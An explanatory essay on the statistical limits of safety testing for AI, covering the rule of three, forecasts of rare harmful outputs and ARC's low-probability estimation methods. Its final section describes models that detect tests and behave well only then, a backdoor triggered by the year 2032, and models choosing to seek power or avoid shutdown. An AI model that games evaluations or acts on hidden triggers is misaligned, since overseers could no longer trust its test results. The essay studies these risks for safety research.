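Aviation standards commonly allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They examined models that extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs, and found that these models still require too much testing.

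They also considered running several separately written programs together. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers may make the same mistake on a difficult case. To rule this out by experiment, engineers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system directly. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

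Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies and each answer may take only seconds. But people use them far more often. If a model passes all 3,000 tests and then answers a billion prompts a day, the test results are compatible with nearly a million failures a day.

Such a test still supports useful claims that nobody can currently prove, such as that a model gives dangerous advice on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind, or that a new version does so less often than the old one. But no number of runs without dangerous advice can show that the model will never give it.

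### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply at least once if someone sends the same prompt 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small probabilities of such responses to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. If the behavior is producing a particular sentence, a tester can calculate that sentence's probability from the probabilities the model gives each successive word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

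Larger sets of prompts tend to include riskier ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of producing the behavior that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to shrink by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and to 1.78 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%.

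The method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extrapolates from the fit. Extreme value theory explains why many kinds of data would follow such a pattern, but it doesn't guarantee that prompts will.

Jones and colleagues therefore tested it. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give particular harmful answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared their method with one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled prompts. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

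| Forecast | Using the ten riskiest prompts | Using all the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

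The last row of the table matters because harm can become likely even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it carries out a task.

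The forecasts covered sets of prompts at most about 1,000 times larger than the samples. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the pattern to a set a million times larger than the sample. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but it depends on the pattern continuing, which the rule of three does not assume. The forecasts can also vary considerably between samples because they use only ten prompts from each.

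### Estimating probabilities without waiting for a failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, is looking for ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with very small language models of one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text and asked how often each would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion runs, but gave each estimation method only as much computation as 65,536 runs use.

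The most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when two particular words both appear, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 million. If a tester makes each word appear half the time, the model fails in a quarter of the runs. Failures are now 25 million times as common, so the tester counts each one as 1/25,000,000 of a failure, which brings the estimated rate back to 1 in 100 million.

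This works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One method splits each run's activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines parts from different runs. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

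*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined the weaknesses of both approaches. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. Recombining activations tended to overestimate the probabilities because the two parts are not really independent.

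Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could be the last of eight steps, each of which has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has occurred. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could score better because its errors were usually overestimates. The new method relies on an approximate description of the model's activations, so its estimates can be wrong even with unlimited computation.

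In the longer term, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to calculate probabilities from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ samples. ARC conjectures that for any network, some explanation of its structure would allow estimates at least as good as those from sampling, for the same amount of computation.

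Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for one simple class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. These networks have many units in each layer, and their parameters are random, as they are before training. The method starts with the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together and, in more accurate versions, relationships among larger groups. Abstract interpretation also follows many inputs through a network at once, but it rounds outward to prove a bound, while this method gives an estimate that can be too high or too low.

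In one test, Wu and colleagues gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Its typical error was under 30% for events with probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, which would hardly ever appear in so few samples. But the advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling.

Training creates a bigger difficulty because the method ignores complicated relationships among units. These relationships usually have little effect in a random network. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they can become much more important in a trained one, so the method would need a way to identify which of them matter.

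Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem by running it, but nobody can yet derive that rate from how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### What can invalidate a clean record

The rule of three applies only to the kind of inputs that the tester sampled. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can be at most ten times higher. A model that passed 3,000 tests would then fail on less than 1% of prompts, instead of less than 0.1%. But this limit does not cover prompts that could never have appeared in the tests. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of levels with the coin at the end without showing what it would do when the coin was elsewhere.

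Runs that depend on one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. If some prompts regularly cause failures and others never do, the effective sample size is about 100, not 3,000, and the tester can conclude only that less than about 3% of prompts regularly cause failures. Developers can also overestimate their evidence if they correct a model's failures and then retest it on the same prompts, because they chose the corrections to pass those tests.

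A judge that misses failures weakens the result too. If the person or program checking the answers detects only half of the harmful ones, 3,000 runs with no detected failures show that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

More test runs do not help if the system can recognize a test and behaves differently during one. A model that misbehaved in half of its real tasks could still pass three billion tests if it detected every one and never misbehaved in them. Christiano argues that AI systems already know when developers are evaluating them, and that a system that wanted to be widely used would do whatever made it look safe.

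Testers can try to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, but some signals are hard to anticipate. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a range so broad that any input the model could receive in use has at least a tiny chance of appearing. A tester would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe across that range. That probability might be far too small to estimate by sampling, which is one reason Wu and Hilton want better methods.

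Developers can also sample from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the riskiest prompts users send and continually updating the forecast. This reduces the difference between test and use, and a model cannot evade the monitoring by behaving well only in tests. Monitoring works best for behavior that a developer can tolerate a few times, such as wrong answers. For a disaster that must not happen even once, it helps only if the danger rises gradually enough for the developer to act before the disaster happens.
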